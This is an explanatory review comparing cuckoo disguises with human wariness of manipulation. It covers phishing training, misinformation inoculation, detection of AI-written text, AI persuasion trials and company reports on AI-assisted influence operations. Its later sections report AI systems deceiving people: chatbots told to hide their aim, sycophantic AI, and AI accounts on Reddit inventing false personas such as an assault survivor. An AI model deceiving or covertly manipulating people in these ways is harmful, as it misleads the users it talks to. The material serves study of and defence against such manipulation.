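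To work out the longer-term effect on prey, Thorogood and colleagues built a mathematical model with a camouflaged, edible form of prey and a conspicuous, distasteful one. Predators are born naive. A predator that eats a distasteful item learns to avoid that form with probability *p*, and one that watches another predator learn does so with the lower probability *qp*. Predators that have learned never attack the conspicuous form again, but they continue to eat the camouflaged one.

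In one example, *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.1, so a predator has a 20% chance of learning from its own meal and a 2% chance of learning from another's. The conspicuous prey are four times as easy to find and begin as 20% of the population. If predators learn only from their own meals, the conspicuous form dies out. If each predator can also watch five others, enough of them learn in time, and the conspicuous form takes over the whole population. Social learning thus lowers the share that a warning colour must reach before it can spread.

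This is the reverse of a rare-morph advantage, because the conspicuous form does better the more common it is. Distasteful insects benefit when predators recognise them, so they do well to look alike. Recognition by hosts harms cuckoos, which therefore do better if they look different from one another.

Hosts can gain from variety too. Liang, Yang and Takasu (2017), in *How can distinct egg polymorphism be maintained in the rufescent prinia*, modelled the population genetics of the plaintive cuckoo and its host, a songbird that lays several distinct types of egg. A host whose eggs look unlike any that the cuckoo copies can recognise a foreign egg more easily. Neither this model nor the warning-colour model combines social learning by hosts with two colours of adult cuckoo.

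### A race between warnings and new disguises

Whether an exploiter gains by changing disguise depends on how quickly its targets become alert to each new one. A second invented example illustrates this.

Let *A* be the share of a population that is alert to the current disguise. Alert individuals warn others, so *A* rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off when few are left to warn. The usual description of such a process is logistic growth,

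d*A*/d*t* = *rA*(1 − *A*),

where *r* is the rate at which alertness spreads. Let *A*₀ be the share that is already alert when a disguise first appears. If the exploiter changes disguise every *T* days, and alertness starts again from *A*₀ each time, the mean alertness it faces is

ln(1 − *A*₀ + *A*₀e^(*rT*)) ÷ (*rT*).

The table gives this mean for several values.

| Days between changes (*T*) | *A*₀ = 0.01, *r* = 1 a day | *A*₀ = 0.01, *r* = 2 a day | *A*₀ = 0.25, *r* = 1 a day |
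|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

With *r* = 1 and *A*₀ = 0.01, alertness spreads to half the population in 4.6 days. An exploiter that keeps one disguise for a month spends most of that time among alert targets, whereas one that changes disguise every three days meets few.

Only the speed of spread relative to the speed of change matters, because the formula contains them only as the product *rT*. If warnings travel twice as fast, the exploiter can cancel the gain by changing disguise twice as often. Generalisation instead raises *A*₀, the share of targets that are alert from the start. At *T* = 3, doubling the speed of warnings raises mean alertness from 0.06 to 0.27, but raising *A*₀ to 0.25 lifts it to 0.58. Without generalisation, warnings would have to spread 3.7 times as fast to reach 0.58.

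Mean alertness is exactly one half when

*T* = (2/*r*) × ln((1 − *A*₀)/*A*₀).

With *r* = 1, this is 9.2 days for *A*₀ = 0.01 and 2.2 days for *A*₀ = 0.25. To keep most of its targets unaware, an exploiter would have to change disguise about four times as often when *A*₀ = 0.25.

After three days, 87% of the population would be alert to the current disguise, so only 29% of those individuals would need to recognise its replacement for the next round to start with an *A*₀ of 0.25. If a share *g* of alert individuals recognise each new disguise, alertness can survive repeated changes only when *g*e^(*rT*) is greater than 1. For *T* = 3 and *r* = 1, *g* must exceed about 5%. Below that, each round starts with fewer alert individuals than the last, until the population depends entirely on new discoveries. Experiments would be needed to measure *g* in people.

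This example probably overstates how well warnings work. Logistic growth assumes that anyone can warn anyone else, but reed warblers mostly alert the pairs next door, so a warning would spread along a strip of reeds at a roughly steady pace instead of multiplying. Somebody must also notice the deception first, because if *A*₀ is zero, alertness stays at zero. And most of the exploitation may happen on the first day of each disguise, when alertness is close to *A*₀ and well below the mean.

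The example also omits factors that could help either the exploiter or its targets. A new disguise may take time or money to prepare, or may be worse than the old one, which would limit how often an exploiter can change. Targets may also forget an old disguise, which could allow the exploiter to use it again.

### The cost of false alarms

A host could protect itself against new disguises by treating every unfamiliar bird as a cuckoo, but it would then raise more false alarms. Signal detection theory can show how widely a host should generalise.

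Suppose, again for illustration, that a host scores each intruder by how much it differs from the cuckoo the host has learned to recognise. Cuckoos in new disguises score 1 on average and other birds score 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The host attacks any bird that scores below a chosen limit, so a higher limit means wider generalisation.

If half of all intruders are cuckoos, and a mistaken attack does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is 2. The host then attacks 84% of cuckoos and 16% of other birds. If only one intruder in ten is a cuckoo, the same limit would produce about 8 correct attacks and 14 mistaken ones for every 100 intruders, which is worse than never attacking. The best limit falls to about 0.9, and the host then attacks 46% of cuckoos and 2% of other birds.

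The best limit would fall by the same amount if cuckoos were still half of all intruders but a mistake did nine times as much harm as a correct attack did good. If cuckoos were rare and mistakes were that harmful, the host should attack only about 12% of the disguised cuckoos. Wide generalisation suits a host that faces many cuckoos and loses little by a mistake. A reed warbler that lives among sparrowhawks and rarely meets a cuckoo has good reason to generalise narrowly, so a cuckoo of an unfamiliar colour can escape attack.

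In the race, a population cannot raise *A*₀ without some disadvantage. The disadvantage is smaller if its members become better at telling exploiters from others, because that reduces both missed cuckoos and false alarms, whereas moving the limit reduces one only by increasing the other.

Experiments have not yet shown which of these social information does. Hämäläinen and Thorogood (2020), in *The signal detection problem of aposematic prey revisited*, combined data from 79 great tits in three experiments with cross and square packets, including the one from 2018. Tits that had watched a video of a disgusted reaction consistently took fewer bitter packets. The tits' own experience also helped, but birds that had eaten seven or fewer bitter items did not clearly improve, and beyond about 20 the improvement no longer depended on the number eaten. The video did not detectably change this pattern.

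Hämäläinen and Thorogood said further experiments would have to distinguish a change in the birds' limit from their getting better at telling packets apart. Each tit in these trials took a fixed number of packets, so one that avoided squares had to take more crosses. The share of squares it took therefore cannot show whether it would also have rejected good food that looked somewhat like a square.

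Some hosts generalise widely after a single experience. Xu, Servedio and colleagues (2023), in *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry*, put 3D-printed eggs in American robin nests, one per nest. Some were beige with brown spots, like a brown-headed cowbird's, and others were light blue, like the robin's own. A day later, the researchers removed any printed egg still there and added a deep blue one. Robins threw out the deep blue egg at 18 of 23 nests that had first held a cowbird-like egg, but at only 9 of 20 that had held a robin-like one (*p* = 0.03).

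A deep blue egg does not look like a spotted beige one, so the robins had evidently become stricter about odd eggs in general. The sample was modest, and the robins were learning about eggs from their own experience rather than about adult birds from neighbours. Still, the result shows that learning is not as narrow in every host and every defence as it is in reed warblers.

Xu and colleagues then modelled how such learning would affect evolution over many generations. In their model, a host discards the largest egg in its nest if it is sufficiently larger than the next largest. Size stands for any visible feature. A host that discards an egg becomes stricter with its second clutch, even if the egg was its own. Both the hosts' initial strictness and the parasites' eggs can evolve.

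Moderate learning made hosts stricter from the start. It also made the parasites' eggs more like the hosts', but only when parasites were fairly scarce, at two cowbird females for every 100 host females. When learning was very strong, the cowbirds' eggs became smaller than the hosts', so strict hosts increasingly threw out their own eggs by mistake, and selection began to favour more tolerant hosts. This outcome depends on the assumption that hosts discard only unusually large eggs. Xu and colleagues expected that, for real hosts in this position, selection would favour discarding unusually small eggs instead.

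## Experiments on whether people's wariness carries over to new disguises

In the English experiment with grey and rufous dummies, reed warblers watched an attack on one colour of cuckoo and then met both colours at their own nest. An equivalent experiment would teach people about one form of manipulation, test them on that form and another, and compare them with people taught about neither. None of the trials below has exactly this design, but several tested people on messages unlike the ones they had learned from. There is much less evidence on whether people who become wary make others wary too.

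### Phishing exercises

Phishing messages imitate a trusted sender to get people to click a link or give away a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations, and anyone who clicks sees a page of advice straight away. The cover story, or lure, usually changes from one exercise to the next, so the exercises test whether someone who has fallen for one disguise becomes harder to catch with another.

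Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. In 2023 the organisation sent each of them about one simulated phishing email a month for eight months, using ten lures in all. It divided the employees at random into five groups. Members of the control group who clicked on a link in an email saw only an error page. In the other four groups, those who clicked got advice, either general or about the email they had clicked on, and either as a page to read or as interactive questions.

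Averaged across the lures, the groups that got advice clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. After adjustment for the lure and for people's earlier clicks, their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower. The choice of lure made far more difference than the advice, as these six examples show.

| Subject of the email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, the four groups with advice |
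|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Groups given advice clicked the login email about two-thirds less often than groups without it, but they clicked the vacation email almost as often as the other groups did. The groups with advice clicked the vacation email about 27 times as often as the login email. A better story would therefore raise an attacker's click rate by much more than the advice lowered it.

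Employees met a new lure almost every month, so most of the small benefit must have carried over from one lure to another. Advice about one particular email seems to have carried over as well as general advice. With all ten lures weighted equally, groups given either kind of advice clicked on about 12.0% of emails, compared with 13.8% in the control group.

Most people in the trial had little chance to learn, so the small effect does not show that people cannot generalise. Only people who clicked got any advice. Fewer than 10% had clicked after the first month, and 56% had by the end. If about 30% of a group had seen the advice at a typical point in the trial, a drop of 1.7 points in the whole group would mean a drop of nearly 6 points among those people. Many of them also barely looked at the advice. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only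 24%.

People who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of later clicking than people who left one unfinished. They may have been more careful to begin with, although people who completed a page of static advice showed no such advantage. Each additional static page completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking, but that figure is hard to interpret because only people who kept clicking could complete several pages.

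The trial also lacks the warbler experiment's comparison between familiar and new disguises. Only one subset of employees received the same email twice, so the results cannot show whether staff learned almost nothing or learned mainly to recognise the email that had fooled them.

Two other studies of phishing training found little or no benefit. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (*Phishing in Organizations*, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. They found that giving people advice after they clicked on a phishing email did not make them more resistant, and may even have made them more likely to click. Ho and colleagues describe a later, smaller trial by Lain's group in which training helped slightly, but no more than emails warning staff of the consequences of failing again.

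That last result suggests a distinction like the one in warblers between adjusting to risk and learning to recognise a threat. If a bare warning works as well as a lesson, the exercise may mainly remind people that phishing exists, not teach them what it looks like. A reminder could help against any lure, but only while people keep it in mind. The annual security course at UC San Diego Health, which covers phishing at length, had no detectable reminder effect. Staff who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue.

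### Teaching the technique instead of the example

Inoculation, also called prebunking, warns people about a manipulation before they meet it and shows them weakened examples. Some versions deal with a single false claim. Others teach people how a technique works, such as using emotional language to mislead, in the hope that they will recognise it in messages on any subject. If this works, an exploiter has to change the technique, not just the story, to avoid being recognised.

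In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025), Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested three kinds of inoculation in five experiments with 11,759 people. The table gives the main effects as *d*, the difference between the average scores of the inoculated and control groups divided by the spread of individual scores. Researchers usually consider an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.

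| Inoculation | Tested on | At once | After 8–9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about one false claim | The same claim | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Game about six techniques | Other posts | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant |
| Video about emotional language | Other posts | 0.30 | Not tested in this experiment | 0.23 |

The text concerned a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether people are warming the climate. Participants estimated what share of scientists agree. Reading the petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80%, but among people who had read the inoculation first, the estimate rose from 85% to 92%. This test was like showing a warbler the same colour of cuckoo it had just seen its neighbours attack. The result shows that people learned, but not that they could apply the lesson to anything else.

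The game and video experiments tested participants on posts they had not seen in training. Maertens and colleagues concluded that people can flexibly apply what they remember to new material. The evidence for this is better for new examples of a familiar technique than for unfamiliar techniques. In the video experiments, the main result was a single score for telling manipulative posts from neutral ones, which does not separate the technique in the video from others.

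The text lost about half its effect in eight days. The paper is inconsistent about how long the videos work. According to its abstract, video inoculation can last a month, which agrees with the figure of 0.23 in the table, but according to its discussion, the effect lost significance within two weeks. Maertens and colleagues thought that the text might last longer than the game because a specific claim is easier to remember and recognise. If so, narrow lessons would last longer but cover fewer disguises. However, the three inoculations differed in too many other ways for the experiments to establish this.

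People's memory of the lesson was the best predictor of how well they resisted. In the last experiment, some participants saw a second video nine days after the first. The effect at 29 days was 0.44 when this video repeated how to recognise emotional language, but 0.26 when it only repeated that misinformation is a threat, about the same as with no second inoculation video.

A reminder of the danger therefore added little here, although warnings alone worked as well as training in the phishing trial. The way people were tested may explain the difference. People asked to rate posts for manipulation are already alert and need to know what to look for, while employees working through a full inbox may know what phishing looks like but not be thinking about it. If so, experiments that ask people to judge messages will overstate how well a lesson protects them when nobody has prompted them to look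 for manipulation.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

The game in the table is *Bad News*, in which players gain followers on an imaginary social network by spreading misinformation. An early randomised experiment, *Good News about Bad News*, found that players rated misleading headlines as less reliable after the game (*d* = 0.60), even though they had trained on different headlines. The lower ratings could mean that players generalised what they had learned, or that the game made them suspicious of all headlines, including true ones.

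A 2023 reanalysis by Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham used signal detection theory to separate the two possibilities. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) summarises the results. In all but two of the data sets, the game made players more suspicious in general and did not make them better at telling true headlines from false ones. In the experiment just described, for example, suspicion rose clearly (*d* = 0.47), but the ability to tell true from false hardly changed (*d* = 0.09).

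Both exceptions had problems. In one, the researchers had invented the false headlines, whereas the true ones had been widely reported, so many players already knew them to be true. In the other, 1,002 people in India became noticeably better at telling true headlines from false ones (*d* = 0.45), but everyone saw one set before the game and another after it, and the second set may have been easier.

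Seabrooke and colleagues therefore gave the same Indian headlines to 150 people of Indian nationality and varied which set came first. They measured accuracy as the chance that a person would rate a true headline as more reliable than a false one. The game had no detectable effect on accuracy (*d* = 0.04) or on general suspicion (*d* = 0.10). The sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.30 reliably but could have missed a much smaller one. Each test also contained only two true headlines.

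One answer to this criticism comes from *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, which points out that researchers chose the test posts because they used a manipulation technique, and that some may contain a kernel of truth. On this view, telling manipulative posts from honest ones matters more than telling true from false. But a player who becomes suspicious of everything does no better by that standard. The same paper notes that most tests used posts the researchers had made up, so there was little evidence on real-world misinformation.

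The video experiments by Maertens and colleagues are a better answer because they compared ratings of manipulative posts with ratings of neutral ones. The gap between the two was wider among people who had seen the video, which would not have happened if they had simply lowered every rating by the same amount. Seabrooke and colleagues object that even a difference between average ratings can reflect greater suspicion as well as better judgement.

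Another response is to add feedback to the game. Seabrooke and colleagues summarise experiments by a group led by Leder, who added exercises in which players learned whether their judgements were right. Among 2,558 people, those who did the exercises became very slightly better at telling true from false (*d* = 0.06), while those who only played the game did not. In another experiment, with 882 people, the improvement was larger (*d* = 0.19) and suspicion fell a little. That experiment had no control group and used the same headlines before and after, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Still, feedback on individual judgements seems a plausible way to reduce both false alarms and missed deceptions.

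### Recognising text by AI systems

A person who could recognise AI-written text in any style would have a defence that did not depend on the story or the technique. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested this over five rounds, gradually making the disguise harder to see through. Each round had 30 articles from American publications and 30 AI-written articles with the same titles. Readers judged which articles were AI-written and explained why.

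Four of the nine readers rarely used AI systems, or never used them for writing. In the first round they identified 57% of the AI articles but also mistook about 52% of the human ones for AI, so they did little better than guessing. They were still confident, and the clues they relied on were misleading. They took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and they expected people to write more grammatically than AI systems, when the opposite was true.

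The other five readers often used AI systems for writing. Nobody had trained them to detect AI text or told them which answers were right. The table gives the share of AI articles each of them recognised, by the AI system that wrote them. In the last round, the researchers gave the system a list of the readers' clues and told it to avoid them.

| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, avoiding the clues |
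|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% |
| 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% |
| 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |

Four of the five readers kept recognising most AI articles through every change, which is much better than reed warblers did with a single change of colour. The exception, Reader 3, had treated slang and contractions as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used them freely. Reader 2 did worst with Claude, missing a fifth of its articles and wrongly labelling 30% of the human ones as AI. Russell and colleagues suggested that this reader relied too heavily on words typical of ChatGPT. Wariness based on one or two clues can fail suddenly when the disguise changes, even in someone who was very accurate before.

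The readers used different clues, so a majority vote among the five was wrong about only 1 of the 300 articles. However, five people are a small sample, and all the articles were in polished American English. The AI systems are also now well behind the best available, so the experiment shows that some experienced people could see through several disguises in early 2025, but not that they still can.

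### How strongly AI systems persuade

Recognising an AI system does not necessarily stop it from changing someone's mind. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive AI systems are. In four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI system. In the first three, the partner argued for a British policy. The researchers measured how far participants' agreement moved on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with that of people who had chatted about something unrelated.

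AI systems moved people's opinions by about 14 points. Ordinary people moved them by 4.7 points, winners of an online persuasion tournament by 7.2, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. After further coaching, in which they could study what the AI system would have said, they still trailed it by about 4 points. In the fourth experiment, people who talked to an AI system gave about 15p more of a £1 bonus to charity than those who talked to professional fundraisers.

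The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. They wrote almost 300 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and answered in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were accurate.

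This makes wariness difficult to teach, because a lesson about emotional language does little against a long list of claims, some of them false. People also had no reliable sense of when to be suspicious. Whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims in the conversation (*r* = 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

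When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the shift had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An AI system may therefore need to reach people repeatedly, or shortly before a decision, to have much practical effect. The participants were also paid to stay in the conversation, and without payment many people would ignore it.

### Whether a label helps

An obvious remedy is to tell people that a message comes from an AI system, and earlier experiments on this had mixed results. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from AI instead of a human, and another in which disclosure made little difference to how persuasive people found messages tailored to their personality.

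Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies. Some saw it labelled as the work of an expert AI system, some saw it labelled as the work of a human policy expert, and some saw no label. The messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points on average. Support rose by about 1 point less with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the AI label made practically no difference compared with no label. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief does not explain the result. Among older people, however, support rose by about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one.

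Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels in live conversations with 1,500 British adults. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy with facts and evidence and was told to hide its aim. One group saw no label. A second saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated. A third saw that notice and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its aim.

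Opinions moved by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 points with the plain AI notice, and only 6.3 points when people also saw the instructions. The plain notice probably failed because at least 98% of people in every group, including the one without a label, already knew that they had talked to an AI chatbot. People who saw the instructions argued back more in their minds and found the conversation more manipulative.

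Showing people the instructions had an estimated benefit for all 60 policies in the experiment, so knowing a persuader's aim and method seems to help whatever the subject. But these people received an accurate warning just before the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test whether people would be warier of the next chatbot without another warning, and they noted that the effect might weaken as people got used to such notices. The effect also depends on honest disclosure, which a determined manipulator would not provide.

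Even a warning about a specific tactic does not always work. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a sycophantic AI system, one that tended to flatter people and agree with them. A plain AI label changed nothing. Labels that disclosed the sycophancy slightly reduced people's trust in the system and made them a little less likely to return to it, but had only a limited effect on how far they followed its advice. The British notice may have worked better because it revealed exactly what the chatbot was about to argue, whereas a label about sycophancy describes a general tendency that people have to spot for themselves. The two experiments differed in too many other ways to settle this.

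### Passing protection on

All these experiments measured whether the training or label protected the people who received it, but none measured whether those people then made others harder to deceive. Most could not have done so, because the participants in the inoculation and persuasion experiments were recruited online and had little reason to meet.

The staff in the healthcare trial did work together, but the trial's design would tend to hide any protection that spread between them. UC San Diego Health assigned individuals to groups, so trained employees could work beside untrained colleagues. If they warned those colleagues about a suspicious email, the control group would click less too, and the training would appear less effective than it was. To measure the spread, researchers would have to train some departments and not others, or train only a few people in each department and test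 the rest.

The nearest evidence comes from Lain and colleagues, who also studied employees' reports of suspicious emails. These reports allowed the company to detect new phishing campaigns quickly, and employees kept sending them over long periods. A group can thus catch a new disguise even if most of its members would not. Suppose that only one person in a hundred recognises and reports a new lure. If 300 people receive it, the chance that at least one of them reports it is

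1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

The company can then block the email or warn everyone at once, which is much faster than warnings spread between neighbouring warblers. This protects people from one campaign at a time, but it may or may not teach them to recognise the next one.

Reporting works because many people receive the same message. A chatbot can say something different to each person, so others may not see the exact claims that one user found suspicious. Users would then have to warn each other about something more general, such as the chatbot's goal or tactics. Unlike a warbler's alarm call, human language can describe these to someone who has not seen the threat. To test whether such warnings help, researchers could teach one person about a manipulation, have that person explain it to a friend, and then test whether the friend recognises both the original manipulation and a new version.

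## Observations of AI manipulation and of the warnings against it

A person using an AI system can change a text as soon as readers learn which features reveal that AI wrote it. Researchers can look for such changes outside the laboratory by counting the words that AI systems overuse, before and after the public hears about those words. AI companies also publish reports on the manipulation they detect, and several research groups have measured how long public warnings take to appear.

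### Words that gave AI text away

In March and April 2024, two studies drew attention to words that had suddenly become common in research papers and in reviews of papers, such as "intricate", "pivotal" and "realm". "Delve" became one of the best-known examples. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked such words in the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million papers posted on the arXiv preprint archive between 2018 and 2024. They counted how often each word occurred per 10,000 abstracts each month, so that growth in the number of papers would not look like growth in a word's use.

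From April 2024, the publicised words became rarer. "Significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising, while "is" and "are", which it tends to avoid, kept falling. Geng and Trotta concluded that authors were still using AI systems but were avoiding or removing the words that had become notorious.

Another group had attributed the fall in "delve" to GPT-4o, an AI system that OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta replied that the fall began too early for that. The timing supports them, but the gap is only about a month, and OpenAI could have adjusted its earlier systems without announcing it.

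Neither explanation requires deception. A researcher who writes English as a second language may use an AI system to polish a draft and then cut the words that sound odd. Another may write without AI but avoid "delve" in case readers suspect AI use. Word counts cannot distinguish these authors from people who want to hide how they produced a paper. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) cautions that such counts show how language is changing but do not directly show how authors use AI.

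Later figures give some idea of which authors changed. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from CHI, a conference on how people use computers. "Delve" occurred 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 in 2024 and 0.06 in 2026. The word had only returned to its level before ChatGPT. It should have become clearly rarer than that if many people who write without AI had also given it up.

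Two other signs of AI writing became more common. "Underscore" also had a reputation as an AI word, yet its frequency at CHI rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23 over the same period. Dashes between words, another widely discussed sign, rose from 1.21 per 1,000 words in 2025 to 2.08 in 2026, the highest rate in the conference's history, although this is only one year's figure. These increases suggest that authors were not avoiding every sign they had heard about.

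Larger collections of papers show a similar pattern. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) found that the share of articles from the publisher MDPI containing "underscores" rose from 0.8% in 2021 to 22.8% in 2025. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, tested 14,484 common words in 2.5 million papers without choosing suspicious ones beforehand. They found 796 words that surged after 2022 and 71 that rose and then dropped, as "delve" did, a ratio of about 11 to 1. They thought that updated AI systems and public awareness could both have contributed to the drop.

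A reader who had learned to look only for "delve" would have lost that clue within about two years. A broader description of the style might have lasted longer. Kosch and colleagues trained a statistical classifier on very common words, such as "of", "this" and "across", to tell 2021–2023 papers from 2024–2026 papers. Given one paper from each period, it would identify the later one about 86% of the time, compared with 58% for a similar split at 2014. The classifier detects when a paper appeared rather than whether its author used AI, and CHI's style had begun to change before AI writing tools were widely available. Still, the result suggests that many small clues together can remain informative after a conspicuous one has disappeared.

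### What AI companies have caught

Scammers have also removed a publicised sign of AI writing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network that stopped using long dashes in its messages after months of online discussion about dashes as a sign of AI. The scammers either asked ChatGPT to leave the dashes out or deleted them by hand. OpenAI inferred that they knew about the discussion.

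This scam resembles the cuckoo's situation more than the changes in research papers do, because the scammers were trying to deceive their targets. However, it is one case, and OpenAI did not report whether the scam worked better without dashes. Another operation in the same report kept them. OpenAI named it "Nine—emdash Line", after the dashes and the nine-dash line that marks China's claims in the South China Sea.

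Many operations use several identities at once. KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write comments in English, Chinese and Urdu, and often to write both a post and its replies. Some of its posts supported cuts to American foreign aid and others opposed them. In a later case, six X accounts posted comments from one batch that a single ChatGPT account had generated, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026).

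Some operators also use AI systems to manage their false identities. In 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that used Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to decide when accounts with invented political personas should comment on, like or share other people's posts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators who posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and investors, to encourage criticism of the country.

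Most of this variety seems to serve a different purpose from a rare cuckoo colour. A crowd of invented people makes an opinion look popular even if no reader has learned to recognise any of them. The variety could also make the operation harder to recognise, but the reports do not separate the two effects.

OpenAI rates the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A Category 1 operation stays on one platform and does not spread beyond its own accounts, while operations in higher categories have reached wider audiences. The table gives the ratings of five operations.

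| Operation | Reported | How the operators disguised themselves | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nine—emdash Line" | October 2025 | Many accounts, often with stock photographs or default names | 2 |
| "Tech and Tariffs" | June 2026 | Short comments and cartoons from false accounts | 1 |
| International Burke Institute | August 2026 | A research institute with copied articles and well-known experts | Low 3 |
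| Iranian articles | October 2026 | Seven invented Western journalists | 4 |
| Social Research Center | October 2026 | A think tank with real employees in Latin America | 5 |

Of these five operations, those with the most reach built a few credible fronts. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the Social Research Center's employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. They interviewed regional experts and wrote original reports. OpenAI said the wider campaign had probably prompted public comments by politicians in several countries. The campaign was the first operation OpenAI had placed in Category 5.

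AI-written text was not the main reason for that success. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* quotes OpenAI as saying that the Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports. The Iranian operators relied on it more for their public work, using it to refine articles and write pitches to editors, and about a dozen real outlets published nearly 100 of the articles. By contrast, the "Nine—emdash Line" accounts wrote many posts, but often the only replies came from other accounts in the same operation.

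Five cases are too few to show that credible fronts work better than variety, especially since OpenAI chose and rated them itself. But they suggest that rewording a message is only a small part of deceiving people.

Google also reported that influence campaigns using AI had limited success at first. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes growing use of AI by hackers and other hostile groups. Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google* reports that Google had seen no breakthrough in the abilities of influence operators. In a passage reposted by MEXC, Google adds that it had found no successful automation in the influence campaigns it observed. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing a shift towards industrial-scale use of AI in hostile activity generally, including hacking. This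 does not show that influence campaigns had begun to persuade more people.

These companies can report only the operations they detect. Clumsy operators are easier to catch, so the published cases may make AI manipulation look less effective than it is. But the companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and CyberScoop quotes Anthropic as saying that its examples were notable rather than typical. This selection may make ordinary misuse look more sophisticated than it is.

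Each company also sees only part of an operation, because such activity is rarely limited to one platform, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The operators' own records can also be misleading. According to CNA, the Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find events they could claim credit for, even if they had played no part in them. The Council on Foreign Relations published an argument that AI companies should report threats routinely, as social media companies do. Regular reports would make changes over time easier to follow, but they would still miss undetected operations.

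### An experiment on Reddit

Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Users can award a symbol called a delta to a commenter who changes their view. According to The Decoder, the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 deltas, or one for every 13 comments.

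The AI systems invented identities to suit their arguments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A person who invented such a history could have been persuasive too, so the deltas do not separate the effect of the AI systems' arguments from that of the false identities.

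It is also hard to judge whether 137 deltas is a large number without a comparison with human comments on similar posts. The researchers decided not to publish their results, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). A delta shows that a real user, who had not signed up for an experiment, said a comment had changed his or her mind, but not whether the change lasted.

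Dataconomy (2025) reports that nobody in the forum flagged the accounts as suspicious. This does not prove that the disguise fooled everyone, since some users may have had doubts and said nothing. 404 Media quotes Reddit's chief legal officer as saying that neither the company nor the moderators knew about the experiment beforehand. The users therefore had no specific warning, so their behaviour indicates how alert such a community is without one, but not how well a warning would protect it.

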